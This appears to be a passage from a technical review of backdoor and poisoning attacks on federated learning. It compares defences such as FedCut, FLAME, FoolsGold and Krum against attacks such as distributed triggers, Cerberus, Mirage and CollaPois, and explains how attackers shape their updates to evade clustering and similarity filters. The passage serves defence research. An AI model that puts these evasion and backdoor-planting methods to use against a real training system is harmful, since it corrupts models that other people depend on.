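Gu and colleagues also varied the number of groups on MNIST. With two, three, four and five groups, accuracy with k-means was 46.4%, 49.5%, 43.2% and 51.9%. Two groups did roughly as much damage as five, which fits the argument that attackers need only one more group than k-means allows for. Accuracy with the median rose from 73.3% with two groups to 79.3% with five, and accuracy with FedCut stayed between 91.8% and 92.2%. On non-IID data, accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 54.1% with k-means and from 91.6% to 92.1% with FedCut.

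The attack also works with fewer attackers. On MNIST with 100 clients, 20 attackers split into four groups reduced accuracy under the k-means defence to 46.9%, and ten reduced it to 76.5%.

### Noise breaks k-means too

Attackers don't need to coordinate to defeat two-cluster k-means. When each malicious client sent random Gaussian noise, accuracy with k-means was 22.4% on MNIST, lower than under the four-group attack, 17.9% on Fashion-MNIST, and 12.6% on CIFAR-10. Under the same noise, accuracy on MNIST was 90.4% with Krum and 90.6% with the median.

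Noise is so effective because k-means aims to minimise the total squared distance between updates and their cluster centres, and perpendicular noise vectors are far from their own centre. Suppose 30 attackers send perpendicular noise vectors of length 1, and the updates of the 70 honest clients are negligibly short in comparison. The correct split, with all 30 attackers in one cluster, gives a total of 29. Putting one attacker in a cluster by itself and the other 29 with the honest clients gives 28.7. The lower total favours the second split, in which the server keeps 29 of the 30 attackers.

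Two-cluster k-means is a weak benchmark because it fails against noise. The four-group results therefore do not show that attackers need sophisticated collusion to beat it.

### How FedCut finds the groups

FedCut treats the clients as a network in which clients with similar updates have strong links. In each round, the server:

1. computes a similarity between 0 and 1 for every pair of updates g_i and g_j;
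2. divides each similarity by the square root of the product of the two clients' total similarities;
3. estimates the number of groups, c, from the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix;
4. averages the matrix with those from all earlier rounds;
5. cuts the network into c groups, keeps the largest and averages its updates.

The similarity in step 1 is

$$A_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|g_i - g_j\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

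where σ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. Unlike cosine similarity, it also depends on the updates' lengths.

In step 3, the server estimates the number of groups from the eigenvalues of the matrix from step 2, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches certain directions. If a network consists of c groups with no links between them, exactly c eigenvalues equal 1 and the rest are smaller. Real groups always have weak links between them, so the server sorts the eigenvalues from largest to smallest and looks for the biggest drop, or eigengap. If the biggest drop comes after the third eigenvalue, the server assumes there are three groups.

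In the example with attackers at −2 and 4, let σ be 0.5. The similarity between an honest client and an attacker at −2 is about 0.00015, and all other similarities between groups are even smaller. Three eigenvalues are close to 1 and the fourth is close to 0, so the server finds three groups. It keeps the ten honest clients and gets an average of 0.1.

The cut in step 5 is a normalised cut. It chooses groups B₁, …, B_c that minimise

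$$\sum_{i=1}^{c} \frac{W(B_i, \bar{B}_i)}{\text{Vol}(B_i)}$$

Here W is the total strength of the links between a group and everyone outside it, and Vol is the total strength of all the links its members have. Dividing by Vol discourages the server from splitting off clients who have strong links to the rest. FedCut uses the c leading eigenvectors to give each client new coordinates, then runs k-means with c clusters. The number of clusters isn't fixed at two.

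FedCut handles mimics, attackers who copy an honest client, separately. If 30 attackers copy one of 70 honest clients, a small σ makes the copies and the original look like one tight group and each of the other 69 honest clients look like a group of one, for a total of 70 groups among 100 clients. When the estimated number of groups exceeds half the number of clients, FedCut treats any group with more than one member as mimics and cuts their links to everyone else. It then estimates the number of groups again, using only values of σ that give fewer groups than half the number of clients. The copied honest client also loses its links, so mimics can exclude it if they accept being excluded themselves.

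Averaging over rounds helps when honest updates vary. Without it, average accuracy across the attacks fell to about 80% when the clients' data were strongly non-IID. But averaging assumes that the same clients take part in every round, which is more realistic for hospitals than for phones. The computation needed to find the eigenvalues also grows with the cube of the number of clients, and Gu and colleagues leave faster methods for very large systems to future work.

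### Counting groups is unreliable when they overlap

FedCut's estimate of c depends on the groups being well separated. *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering* (2007) says that the eigengap works well when clusters are very pronounced, but becomes less effective as they get noisier or overlap. *An Automated Spectral Clustering for Multi-scale Data* (2019) adds that the eigengap works poorly when clusters have different scales. This could be a problem if tight groups of attackers sit beside a looser group of honest clients.

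The eigengap can also give the wrong number of clusters on ordinary data. In *A Robust Spectral Clustering Algorithm for Sub-Gaussian Mixture Models with Outliers* (2019), the eigengap gave eight clusters for MNIST, which has ten digits, and two for another dataset that has three. Those were clusters of data, not client updates, so the error rates don't carry over to FedCut. But if FedCut finds one group too few, honest clients and attackers can end up in the same group, as they do under two-cluster k-means.

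The choice of σ adds another difficulty. FedCut tries several values and picks the one with the largest eigengap, but a very large σ also produces a large gap because it makes all updates look alike. In the 18-client example, σ = 50 gives a slightly larger gap than σ = 0.5, so the server would find a single group and keep every client. Gu and colleagues noticed the same problem in their experiments and limited σ to a range they chose for each dataset, from 1 to about 32 for MNIST and from 0.1 to about 32 for CIFAR-10. An operator with a new model would have to find a suitable range without knowing who the attackers are.

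Gu and colleagues report that the eigengap still gave good estimates when the honest clients' data were non-IID. Under the four-group attack with strongly non-IID data and 30 attackers, FedCut reached 91.9% accuracy on MNIST and 89.2% on Fashion-MNIST. These encouraging results depend on how far the groups were from the honest clients, and Gu and colleagues do not give the offsets they used.

### Would real attackers stay so far away?

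FedCut's proof assumes that every attacker outside the honest radius κ is more than Cκ from the honest average, where C is "a large constant". Under this and the other assumptions, if a share α of the clients is malicious, the server's average is very likely to be within about ακ of the honest average. In the 18-client example, most honest values lie within 0.2 of their average, while the attackers at −2 and 4 are about ten and twenty times as far away, respectively.

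Attackers have little reason to keep such a distance. In Gu and colleagues' threat model, attackers can see every client's update, so they could estimate κ and send updates just outside it, a case the proof does not cover.

The attackers could also move inside the radius κ and make their updates different enough to avoid looking like mimics. Gu and colleagues argue that the server can treat a single attacker within κ as honest, because that attacker can do only limited damage. But small shifts from several attackers can add up. If 30 of 100 clients sit at the edge of the radius on the same side, they can move the average by up to 0.3κ in every round. That shift is consistent with the proof's bound, and it may not lower accuracy much. The tests don't show whether it could plant a backdoor, because they measured only the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

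The comparison with other defences also gives FedCut an advantage. The attacks included two by Fang and colleagues, one designed against Krum and one against the trimmed mean, but none designed against FedCut. Gu and colleagues created the multi-group attack themselves, and it exploits the assumption that there are two clusters, which FedCut does not make. FedCut's lowest MNIST accuracy in the main tests was 91.9%, compared with 41.1% for Krum, but Krum's figure comes from the attack designed against it.

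Researchers have since studied attackers who adjust their behaviour during training. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) describes a malicious server that directs a mix of targeted and untargeted attackers in real time. Its defence does not need to count the groups, because it compares each client's behaviour with a gradient estimated from that client's past updates. Shaaban and colleagues report that detection and recovery restored accuracy to over 90% within a few rounds. As with FedCut, the same researchers designed both the attack and the defence.

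### Keeping only a majority cluster

FLAME can apply its majority rule without knowing how many groups the attackers form, and splitting up doesn't help them. In the 18-client example, the cluster must have at least ten members. The ten honest clients meet that minimum, but the eight attackers are too few to form a cluster, whether they all sit at −2, split into two groups of four, or take eight different positions.

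*A Vision-Language Pre-training Model-Guided Approach for Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) still uses this rule. It compresses the clients' models with principal component analysis, then clusters them using HDBSCAN with a minimum cluster size of at least half the clients.

The same attack can therefore have opposite results depending on how the server decides which clients to keep. The table assumes that attackers are a minority. "Close to honest" means that the attackers' updates lie among the honest ones but differ from each other.

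| Decision rule | One tight group | Several tight groups | Scattered | Close to honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of two k-means clusters | Discarded | Some kept | Most kept | Many kept |
| Largest of the estimated groups (FedCut) | Discarded | Discarded if the count is right | Discarded if the count is right | Kept |
| Majority cluster only (FLAME) | Discarded | Discarded | Discarded | Kept |
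| Penalty for similar clients (FoolsGold) | Penalised | Penalised | Kept | Kept if different enough |

Scattering helps attackers against FoolsGold, but it causes FLAME to discard them. If a server used both rules, the attackers' only good option would be to stay close to the honest clients without being too similar to any single client.

FedCut's rule and FLAME's rule also differ when attackers outnumber honest clients. If 60 of 100 clients are attackers and they form three groups of 20, the 40 honest clients are still the largest group, and FedCut can keep them. FLAME cannot, because it needs a cluster of at least 51. This advantage has little practical value, since attackers who know they are a majority can unite, and FedCut's proof covers only cases where attackers are less than half the clients.

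Attackers have to move their updates closer to the honest cluster to get past FLAME's filter, and that weakens the attack. Suppose all updates have length 1, the honest ones point in roughly the same direction, and the attackers want to push the model at a right angle to it. Without a filter, an attacker can put the full length of its update into that push. An attacker that has to stay within 30 degrees of the honest direction can put in at most half, and one that has to stay within 15 degrees only about a quarter. If the attackers form groups that lean to different sides, their pushes partly cancel and the attack gets even weaker, so attackers with a shared goal do better against this filter if they all lean the same way.

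The rule does not make clear how close the attackers' updates must be to the honest ones. *Fedward* (2023) criticises FLAME for setting no limit on the distance between honest and malicious models. A gradual series of malicious updates can connect the honest cluster to updates further out, as in Nguyen and colleagues' test with varied shares of poisoned data. Variety helped those attackers by linking them to the honest clients, whereas in Gu and colleagues' attack it separates the attackers from one another.

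A cluster that contains most of the clients can still consist mostly of attackers. With 30 attackers among 100 clients, a majority cluster has at least 51 members. If it includes all 30 attackers, it may include as few as 21 honest clients.

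## Can a backdoor be divided so that each attacker plants a different part?

Colluding clients can cut a backdoor's trigger into pieces and each train on a different piece. This makes their updates differ without added noise or decoy groups. *DBA* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2020) calls this a distributed backdoor attack. In its main image tests, the trigger is four short bars of white pixels. Each of four malicious clients adds one bar to some of its images and changes the labels of those images (to 2 for MNIST). The attackers later activate the backdoor with images that have all four bars, a pattern that no client trained on.

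The whole trigger works better than any of its pieces. In one example, the poisoned model still read a handwritten 4 correctly when the image had any one of the trigger's four bars, but read it as a 2 when it had all four. The trigger can also be non-visual. On a dataset of loan records, three attackers each set two features, such as the number of bankruptcies, slightly above their usual maximum.

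### Why the pieces produce different updates

Take a one-layer model in which every pixel has a weight towards every digit, and a trigger of four pixels that are otherwise always black. To plant the backdoor, the attackers raise the weights from those pixels to the digit 2. A client's training changes only the weights of pixels that are lit in its images, so a client that trains on one trigger pixel changes one of the four weights. If each attacker's change has length 1, the four changes are

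$$(1,0,0,0),\quad (0,1,0,0),\quad (0,0,1,0),\quad (0,0,0,1)$$

Any two of these vectors are perpendicular, so their cosine similarity is 0. Their sum is (1, 1, 1, 1). An image with one trigger pixel gains 1 point towards being classified as a 2, and an image with all four gains 4. If the model needs 3 points to change its answer, the whole trigger changes it but a single pixel does not.

Splitting the trigger still halves the attackers' combined push, as the earlier calculation predicts for four perpendicular updates. Four clients that all trained on the whole trigger could each send (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which also has length 1. Their updates would sum to (2, 2, 2, 2), and the whole trigger would gain 8 points instead of 4. But if the server leaves out one attacker, the model only lacks one piece of the trigger, whereas with cancelling perturbations stray noise would enter the model.

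Real updates overlap more than this, because all four attackers label their poisoned images as 2s and so share a general push towards that digit. If this shared part were as long as each attacker's own part, any two attackers' updates would have a similarity of 0.5, and FoolsGold would typically give each attacker half weight.

The attackers also have to arrange the pieces carefully. When Xie and colleagues put one piece in each corner of the image, the attack rarely worked, perhaps because image networks combine information from small neighbouring areas. Timing also matters if the attackers scale up their updates, because sending all the scaled updates in the same round ruined the model's main-task accuracy.

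### Tests against FoolsGold and other defences

Xie and colleagues compared the distributed attack with one by a lone attacker who trained on the whole trigger, keeping the number of poisoned pixels about equal. Each round had ten clients, and the attackers took part in every round. Under FoolsGold on MNIST, the distributed backdoor worked 91.55% of the time by round 30, compared with 2.91% for the lone attacker's.

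The weights that FoolsGold assigned put this result in a different light. (Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.)

| Dataset | Weight of each distributed attacker | Their total | Lone attacker's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.99 | 3.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.87, 0.26, 0.37, 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.79 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.88, 0.87, 0.34, 0.26 | 2.35 | 0.99 |
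| Loan records | 0.31, 0.31, 0.57 | 1.18 | 0.98 |

On MNIST, FoolsGold gave the lone attacker full weight, so it did not stop that attack by detecting it. The distributed attack had four clients at nearly full weight instead of one, which shows that training on different pieces of the trigger made the attackers look unrelated on MNIST. On the other datasets, FoolsGold gave 7 of the 11 distributed attackers a weight below 0.4, which Xie and colleagues attribute to the attackers' shared target label. The tests against defences did not include a comparison with four clients that all trained on the whole trigger, so they do not show how much the split helps against FoolsGold.

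The distributed attack also did better than the lone attack against RFA, which replaces the average with an approximate geometric median. On all four datasets, the distributed attackers' updates were on average closer to that median than the lone attacker's. On Tiny-ImageNet, the lone attack failed for at least 80 rounds while the distributed one succeeded. Against Multi-Krum, the distributed attack was more effective on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but neither attack did well on MNIST or the loan records. Against Bulyan, the distributed attack succeeded only on CIFAR-10.

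Without a defence, the distributed backdoor lasted longer. Fifty rounds after a one-off attack on MNIST, it still worked 89% of the time, compared with 21% for the lone attacker's backdoor. Xie and colleagues then let the lone attacker attack as often as the distributed group, with a correspondingly smaller share of poisoned data each time. The distributed attack still did better on MNIST and the loan records, but the lone attack did better on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. The advantage of splitting a backdoor therefore depends partly on how the comparison divides the poisoned data among attacks.

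### Different from each other, but also from honest clients

Attackers have to resemble the honest clients to get past FLAME, and differing from each other doesn't help. Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Federated Learning Through Frequency Domain* that clustering with HDBSCAN can stop the distributed attack, because its updates point in a clearly different direction from honest ones.

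The main tests used IID data and 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, and the server chose 10 clients at random in each round. It therefore chose two or more attackers in only about one round in 250. FLAME almost never had two malicious updates to compare, so it made little difference whether the attackers resembled each other. The tests measured how far a single attacker's update differed from those of honest clients.

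Attackers who face both FoolsGold and FLAME have to satisfy two conflicting requirements. Suppose the honest updates all point in one direction and each attacker's update lies at an angle θ to it. If the attackers deviate in mutually perpendicular directions, as the pieces of a trigger do in the one-layer example, the similarity between any two of them is

$$\cos^2 \theta$$

At 30 degrees from the honest direction, the attackers have a similarity of 0.75 to each other, enough for FoolsGold to exclude them if some other client's update resembles no one else's. FoolsGold would also penalise honest clients this similar to each other. To get below 0.38, where FoolsGold gives full weight, the attackers have to move about 52 degrees from the honest direction. FLAME can then easily separate them from the honest cluster. Evading both defences is easier when honest updates vary. Xie and colleagues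 found that the distributed attack beat RFA and FoolsGold more easily on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet when the data were less IID.

Qiao and colleagues' attack, Chironex, prioritizes keeping malicious updates close to honest ones. Each malicious client trains an honest model on its clean data, then trains a poisoned model with one penalty for moving away from the honest model and another for relying on a few neurons that respond mainly to the backdoor. On Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor worked about 97.6% of the time under FLAME. FLAME's filter missed about 80% of the malicious updates on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, several times the rate for the other attacks tested, including the distributed one. It also rejected around 40% of honest updates.

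### Cerberus Poisoning

Lyu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning with Cerberus*, designed an attack that pursues both aims. It does not split the trigger. All the attackers use the same trigger, which they adjust during training so that the model learns it with as little change as possible. In simplified form, the attackers minimise

$$\sum_i \left(L_i^{\text{clean}} + L_i^{\text{backdoor}}\right) + \alpha \sum_i \|h_i - h_i^{\text{clean}}\| + \beta \sum_{i,j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

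Here h_i is attacker i's poisoned model, and h_i^clean is the model it would have trained without poison. The first sum makes the model accurate on both ordinary and poisoned data. The term with α keeps h_i close to h_i^clean, and the term with β penalises similarity between the attackers' poisoned models. The attackers share these models through the adversary to calculate the last term.

The method therefore does penalise similarity between malicious models, but the penalty is tiny. Lyu and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so with four attackers the penalty can add at most 0.0016 to the quantity they minimise. It is also calculated from complete models, whereas FoolsGold compares updates. Complete models all start from the same shared model, so they can be nearly parallel even when their updates differ.

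Lyu and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-100 (photographs in 100 classes), Fashion-MNIST and loan records, all with non-IID data. On the two image datasets, at most 4 of the 20 clients in a round were malicious. They report that the attack evaded all 13 defences on all three datasets. Only one of the 13, FoolsGold, measures similarity between clients, and none is a clustering defence like FLAME or DeepSight.

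| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success on CIFAR-100 | Success on loan records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity between clients | FoolsGold | 91.5% | 99.97% |
| Clustering | None | Not tested | Not tested |
| Comparison with the server's own data | FLTrust | 94.6% | 100% |
| Robust averages and outlier removal | Trimmed mean, median, Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, RFA, DnC | 81.8–99.7% | 99.98–100% |
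| Added noise | CRFL, FedCDP, FedLDP, FL-WBC | 89.7–95.5% | 99.98–100% |

When each part of the attack was removed in turn, losing the similarity penalty made almost no difference. Without it, success against FoolsGold on the loan records fell from 99.97% to 99.96%, and the attack still succeeded 99.8% of the time on Fashion-MNIST. But without the trigger adjustment, success against FoolsGold on the loan records fell to zero. The penalty for moving away from the honest model made no real difference on the loan records, though it helped against Krum on Fashion-MNIST.

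Adjusting a trigger to suit the model also makes it unclear how much of these success rates is due to the backdoor. Some patterns can fool even an unpoisoned model, and the adjustment makes the trigger more like them. Lyu and colleagues limit how far the trigger can change and argue that one that works without poisoning is hard to find in practice, but they do not report how often their adjusted triggers fool an unpoisoned model.

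In the same experiments, the distributed attack succeeded under FoolsGold only 0.44% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 0.85% on the loan records. Xie and colleagues had reported a fast success under FoolsGold on loan records, but their attackers made up three of the ten clients in every round, which may explain some of the difference. An attack in which all the malicious clients used the same unadjusted trigger succeeded 72.7% of the time under FoolsGold on CIFAR-100, although the argument for splitting implies that it should do worse than the distributed attack. Lyu and colleagues do not give the weights FoolsGold assigned, so it is unclear whether it penalised the distributed attackers or they were too weak to succeed anyway.

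### How few attackers can share a trigger?

The original distributed attack needs one malicious client for each piece of the trigger. A later version makes the backdoor last longer by assigning a different client to every combination of pieces except the empty one and the whole trigger. For m pieces, that takes 2^m − 2 clients, which is 14 for four pieces and 510 for nine. A system with 100 clients is therefore too small for the nine-piece version.

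Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *SADBA*, try to keep the benefit of many combinations with fewer clients. Their self-adaptive attack spreads a sample of the combinations evenly over however many clients the adversary has. In each image, it places the trigger where the result most resembles images of the target class. The malicious clients compare their progress and adjust how long and how fast they train.

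Feng and colleagues give the minimum share of malicious clients as 1% of 100 clients or 0.1% of 1,000, which is one client in both cases. This is the minimum for starting the attack, and they do not show that one client is enough for it to succeed. A single client would also have to plant every piece, so the attack would no longer be distributed. They also describe the attack as adapting to any number of clients from one per piece to one per combination, which implies a higher minimum of four clients for four pieces and nine for nine.

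The evidence that the backdoor persists is more direct. Each malicious client took part in only one round, and with a four-piece trigger on Fashion-MNIST, the backdoor still worked 49.1% of the time 50 rounds later, compared with 30.8% for the version that uses every combination. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the attack is not fully optimised for some strongly non-IID data.

They also claim that current defences are ineffective against the attack, but they give no results for any defence. One of the two papers they cite for this claim presents an attack on object detectors. The attackers' training includes a penalty for looking anomalous, and Feng and colleagues name k-means among the methods the penalty could target. But without a test against clustering, there is no reason to think the attack evades it any better than the original one did in Qiao and colleagues' experiments.

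### Attackers who work independently

Malicious updates can also differ because the attackers are unaware of each other. For example, several companies might train a recommendation model together while each secretly tries to make it favour its own products. In *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one behind FLAME, tested up to eight independent attackers, each with its own 24-pixel trigger and target class.

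The table compares one attacker, averaged over the eight triggers, with all eight attacking at once. The attackers took part in every round and did not scale up their updates.

| Dataset | Backdoor success, one attacker | Backdoor success, eight attackers | Main-task accuracy, one attacker | Main-task accuracy, eight attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 99.4% | 84.8% | 87.5% | 84.1% |
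| MNIST | 97.2% | 84.8% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.9% | 76.8% | 77.2% | 76.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 94.3% | 0.02% | 52.9% | 38.3% |

On three datasets, most of the backdoors could coexist. On Tiny-ImageNet, all eight failed, although each worked when planted alone. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the model may have been too small, or the classes too many, for it to learn everything at once. One trigger, a single column of pixels, did poorly on the other datasets, which they attribute to its shape. Competition between the backdoors must also have played a part, because on CIFAR-10 that trigger succeeded only 27% of the time with all eight attackers present, while no trigger scored below 74% alone. All eight triggers also started in the same corner of the image, so they shared pixels even though they were meant to produce different answers.

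These attackers had an unusually strong position, because the server used only ten clients per round and eight of them were always attackers. In another test, each attacker took part only once, ten rounds after the previous one, with an update scaled up a hundredfold. Each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but its success rate had dropped to nearly zero by the time the next attacker took part.

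Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Infighting in the Dark*, trace the interference to how the model represents triggered images. They found that ordinary attacks teach the model to group these images separately from the normal images of the target class. Independent attackers tend to build similar groups using the same little-used neurons, but each needs those neurons to lead to a different answer, so only the dominant attacker's backdoor works.

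Li and colleagues' attack, Mirage, avoids the conflict by making the model's features for triggered images resemble those of normal images in the target class. Each attacker trains a small detector on the shared model's feature extractor to distinguish triggered images from normal ones, changes the trigger until the detector fails, and repeats the process. Attackers with different targets therefore use different parts of the model without communicating. Li and colleagues report an average success rate above 97%, which stays above 90% after 900 rounds, and say that Mirage bypasses existing defences.

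Independent attackers with one client each are hard for FoolsGold to detect because their updates may not resemble any other client's, unlike those of the five groups of sybils in its original tests. The overlap that Li and colleagues found suggests that attackers with different targets may still send similar updates, although they examined how the model represents images, not the similarity between updates. Nguyen and colleagues did not test any clustering or similarity defence. They found that norm clipping had almost no effect on the backdoors. Adding noise reduced the backdoors' success rate on CIFAR-10 from 77% to 56%, but also cut main-task accuracy from 76% to 42%.

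Attackers with different goals also lose the advantage of acting together, because their updates don't reinforce one another. A single adversary who wants several backdoors can at least reduce the interference between them. *Act in Collusion* (2024) describes an attack that gives each malicious client its own target, uses triggers that are easy to tell apart and adds a replay step to reduce conflicts between the updates. The attack may still weaken when the targets overlap substantially or there are too many malicious clients.

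## What if honest clients differ from one another as much as attackers do?

Defences that trust the largest group of updates rely on honest updates being similar. With non-IID data they often aren't, because each update depends on the client's own data. Suppose ten clients train a model whose three parameters control how well it recognises cats, dogs and horses respectively. Eight clients are honest. Four of them have only cat photos and send updates close to (1, 0, 0), three have only dog photos and send updates close to (0, 1, 0), and one has only horse photos and sends (0, 0, 1). The other two clients collude to stop the model recognising horses, and both send (0.9, 0, −0.44).

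| Server's rule | Clients it keeps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | All ten | (0.58, 0.30, 0.01) |
| Larger of two k-means clusters | Four cat clients, two attackers | (0.97, 0, −0.15) |
| Majority cluster only | Four cat clients, two attackers | (0.97, 0, −0.15) |
| FoolsGold | The horse client | (0, 0, 1) |

The attackers have a cosine similarity of 0.9 to the cat clients, so k-means puts them in the same cluster and groups the dog clients with the horse client. A server that requires a majority cluster, as FLAME does, needs a cluster of at least six of the ten clients, and the only close group of that size is again the cat clients plus the attackers. Both rules discard half the honest clients and keep both attackers. With plain averaging, the model would at least have learned about dogs, and the one horse client would have narrowly outweighed the attackers.

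Removing the attackers doesn't solve the problem. A majority of the eight honest clients is five, and no close group is that large. Counting the groups first, as FedCut does, would not save the dog and horse clients either, because the server still keeps only the largest group. (FedCut did well on non-IID data in its own tests, which suggests that the honest clients there still formed one group.)

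FoolsGold stops the attack, but it also gives a weight of 0 to every cat and dog client, because each one's update nearly matches another's. Only the horse client's update is unlike all the others. If the eight honest clients had eight different classes, their updates would be roughly perpendicular, and two colluders sending the same unrelated update would stand out. FoolsGold works best in this case, but a majority rule does worst, because the colluders would form the only cluster.

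Real clients rarely divide so neatly, but the same factors affect them. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, attribute diverging update directions to small local datasets and to differences in clients' labels, data features and users. They also warn that MNIST can make results look more general than they are, because its digits vary little within a class and differ clearly between classes.

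### Losing rare classes without an attacker

Robust averages have the same weakness as majority clustering, and researchers have measured it with no attackers present. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which each client sends a single number. If six honest clients send 1 and five send −1, the average is about 0.09, but the median is 1 and Krum also selects 1, so the five clients that sent −1 have no influence.

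They then trained a model with 20 honest clients on an imbalanced version of MNIST, in which each digit had only a fraction as many examples as the digit before it.

| Accuracy with no attackers | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% |
| Median | 97.7% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 98.6% | 82.6% |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, the lower figures correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. Accuracy could stay above 80% only because those digits also dominated the test images. An operator watching only accuracy might accept a loss of 10 or 15 points in exchange for security without noticing that the model had never learned most of the digits.

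Larger training batches reduce the random variation in each client's update, but not the differences that arise because clients hold different data, such as when one client has no 8s. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that, even on some simple convex problems with no attackers, the median, the geometric median and Krum never reach the best model. *SpectralKrum* (2025) adds that when honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median may fall between them and match no client's direction.

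Attackers can exploit the differences between honest clients by all mimicking one of them. Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on MNIST with 5 attackers among 25 clients, and found that Krum's accuracy was 90.4% with IID data and 37.3% with non-IID data. The median's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 64.3%, while plain averaging lost less than a percentage point.

The remedy in the same paper is to put clients into small random groups, average the updates within each group, and apply Krum or a median to the averages. Groups of two halve the variance between honest inputs, but they also spread the attackers' influence. If 20% of clients are malicious, about 36% of random pairs contain at least one attacker. This trade-off may suit a rule that only needs a good central value, but a clustering defence could no longer tell which member of a suspicious pair to reject.

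### Does FoolsGold need honest clients to differ?

The original tests of FoolsGold gave each honest client data from a different class. To test the effect of overlapping data, Fung and colleagues ran a separate experiment with ten honest clients and five sybils on MNIST and VGGFace2. They varied the share of each honest client's data that came from all the classes instead of just one, and independently varied the same share for the sybils, both in steps of 25%.

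To create a sybil, the experimenters built a dataset as they would for an honest client, then relabelled all its 0s (or the corresponding class of faces) as 1s. The poisoned share of a sybil's data ranged from 100% down to 10%, with the rest an ordinary mixture of classes.

FoolsGold stopped the attack throughout the grid. On MNIST, the attack success rate was 0.2% or 0.3% in all 25 combinations. Fung and colleagues report a maximum below 1% for both datasets, although their chart shows 1.2% for one combination on VGGFace2. They attribute the result to the randomness of training. Honest clients train on different batches, so their updates differ even when their data comes from the same mixture, while the sybils' updates share a poisoned component.

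This is evidence against the objection, raised by Baruch and colleagues, that FoolsGold works only on non-IID data. But parts of the grid are easier tests than they look. When everyone has data from all the classes, ten honest clients train the model to label 0s correctly and only five sybils train it to mislabel them, so the attack might well have failed under plain averaging. Fung and colleagues do not report results for the grid without a defence. FoolsGold also passed the harder test, in the corner of the grid where the honest clients have mixed data and the sybils have only mislabelled examples.

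The grid covers one group size and one attack, in which every sybil makes the same label change. It reports attack success but not honest clients' weights, so it cannot show how many of them FoolsGold wrongly penalised. With IID data, these wrong penalties would hardly affect the model, because any client that keeps its weight has data much like everyone else's.

The set-up probably kept false accusations down because clients sent single gradients, which are noisy, and the server compared only the current round's updates. Training locally for longer or comparing running totals of updates would make honest clients with similar data look more alike. FoolsGold could then penalise them, as it did in the noise attack by Siriwardhana and colleagues.

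### Attackers who stay together while honest clients scatter

Scattered honest updates partly cancel out, so a small group of clients pushing steadily in one direction can have a large effect. Lai, Khalil and colleagues (2025) based their CollaPois attack on this idea in *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning*. They observed that in ordinary data poisoning, where each malicious client trains on its own poisoned data, the malicious updates scatter about as much as honest ones, which weakens the attack.

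CollaPois removes it. The attacker pools the data of all the hijacked clients, adds triggers to some of it and trains a complete backdoored model, X. Whenever the server picks a hijacked client, that client sends

$$\psi\,(X - w_t)$$

where w_t is the current shared model and ψ is a random number, between 0.9 and 1 in the experiments. Every hijacked client therefore pulls the shared model towards the same target, round after round, without having to train on anything.

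The main theorem concerns how many attackers it takes to move the model closer to X in a single round. Fewer attackers are needed when the angles between honest updates and the attackers' shared direction are larger and vary more. This is because an honest client resists the attack in proportion to the cosine of its angle. In the worst case, where honest clients all pull against the attackers, the attackers' combined push has to exceed the sum of those cosines.

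The direction of this result is sound, but the formula is unreliable where it gives the smallest share of attackers. Lai and colleagues replace the cosine of an angle β by 1 − β²/2, which is accurate only for small angles. If every honest client resists at 60 degrees, the formula gives a minimum of 32% attackers, close to the exact 34%. At 80 degrees it gives less than 3%, while the exact answer is 15%. With exact cosines, 1% of clients would suffice only if the angle exceeded 89 degrees. Honest updates can be that close to perpendicular, but success in the theorem also means only some movement towards X, which is much less than a working backdoor.

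#### The experiments

Lai and colleagues used two datasets. Sentiment has over a million tweets split among 5,600 clients, and FEMNIST has about 805,000 handwritten characters split among 3,400. They varied how unevenly the classes were distributed across clients, from nearly IID to each client's data being concentrated in a few classes. The attacker controlled 0.1%, 0.5% or 1% of clients, and the server selected about 1% of all clients per round. The trigger was a slight warping of the image or a fixed term in the text.

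With 1% of clients hijacked and no defence, the backdoor worked 83.3% of the time on the most uneven data and 79.9% on the most even. This trend fits the theory but is small. If differences among honest clients were the main reason the attack succeeded, the attack should have done much worse on nearly IID data, where it needs far more than 1% of clients according to the theorem. The attack's steady pull towards one model over many rounds probably matters more.

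The results against defences were as follows, again with 1% of clients hijacked:

| Defence | How it works | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| DP-optimizer | Clips gradients and adds noise | Attack success as high as 89.0% |
| NormBound | Clips updates and adds noise | Attack success as high as 91.6% |
| Krum | Selects a central update | Resisted the backdoor, but cut ordinary accuracy by 24.9% on average |
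| Robust learning rate | Reverses changes that too few clients agree on | Resisted the backdoor, but cut ordinary accuracy by 61.5% on average |
| FoolsGold and clustering | Compare clients with each other | Not tested |

The attack may not have caused the accuracy losses in the third and fourth rows. Krum loses accuracy on non-IID data even when every client is honest, and a rule that requires clients to agree on each parameter will reverse many useful changes if honest clients rarely agree.

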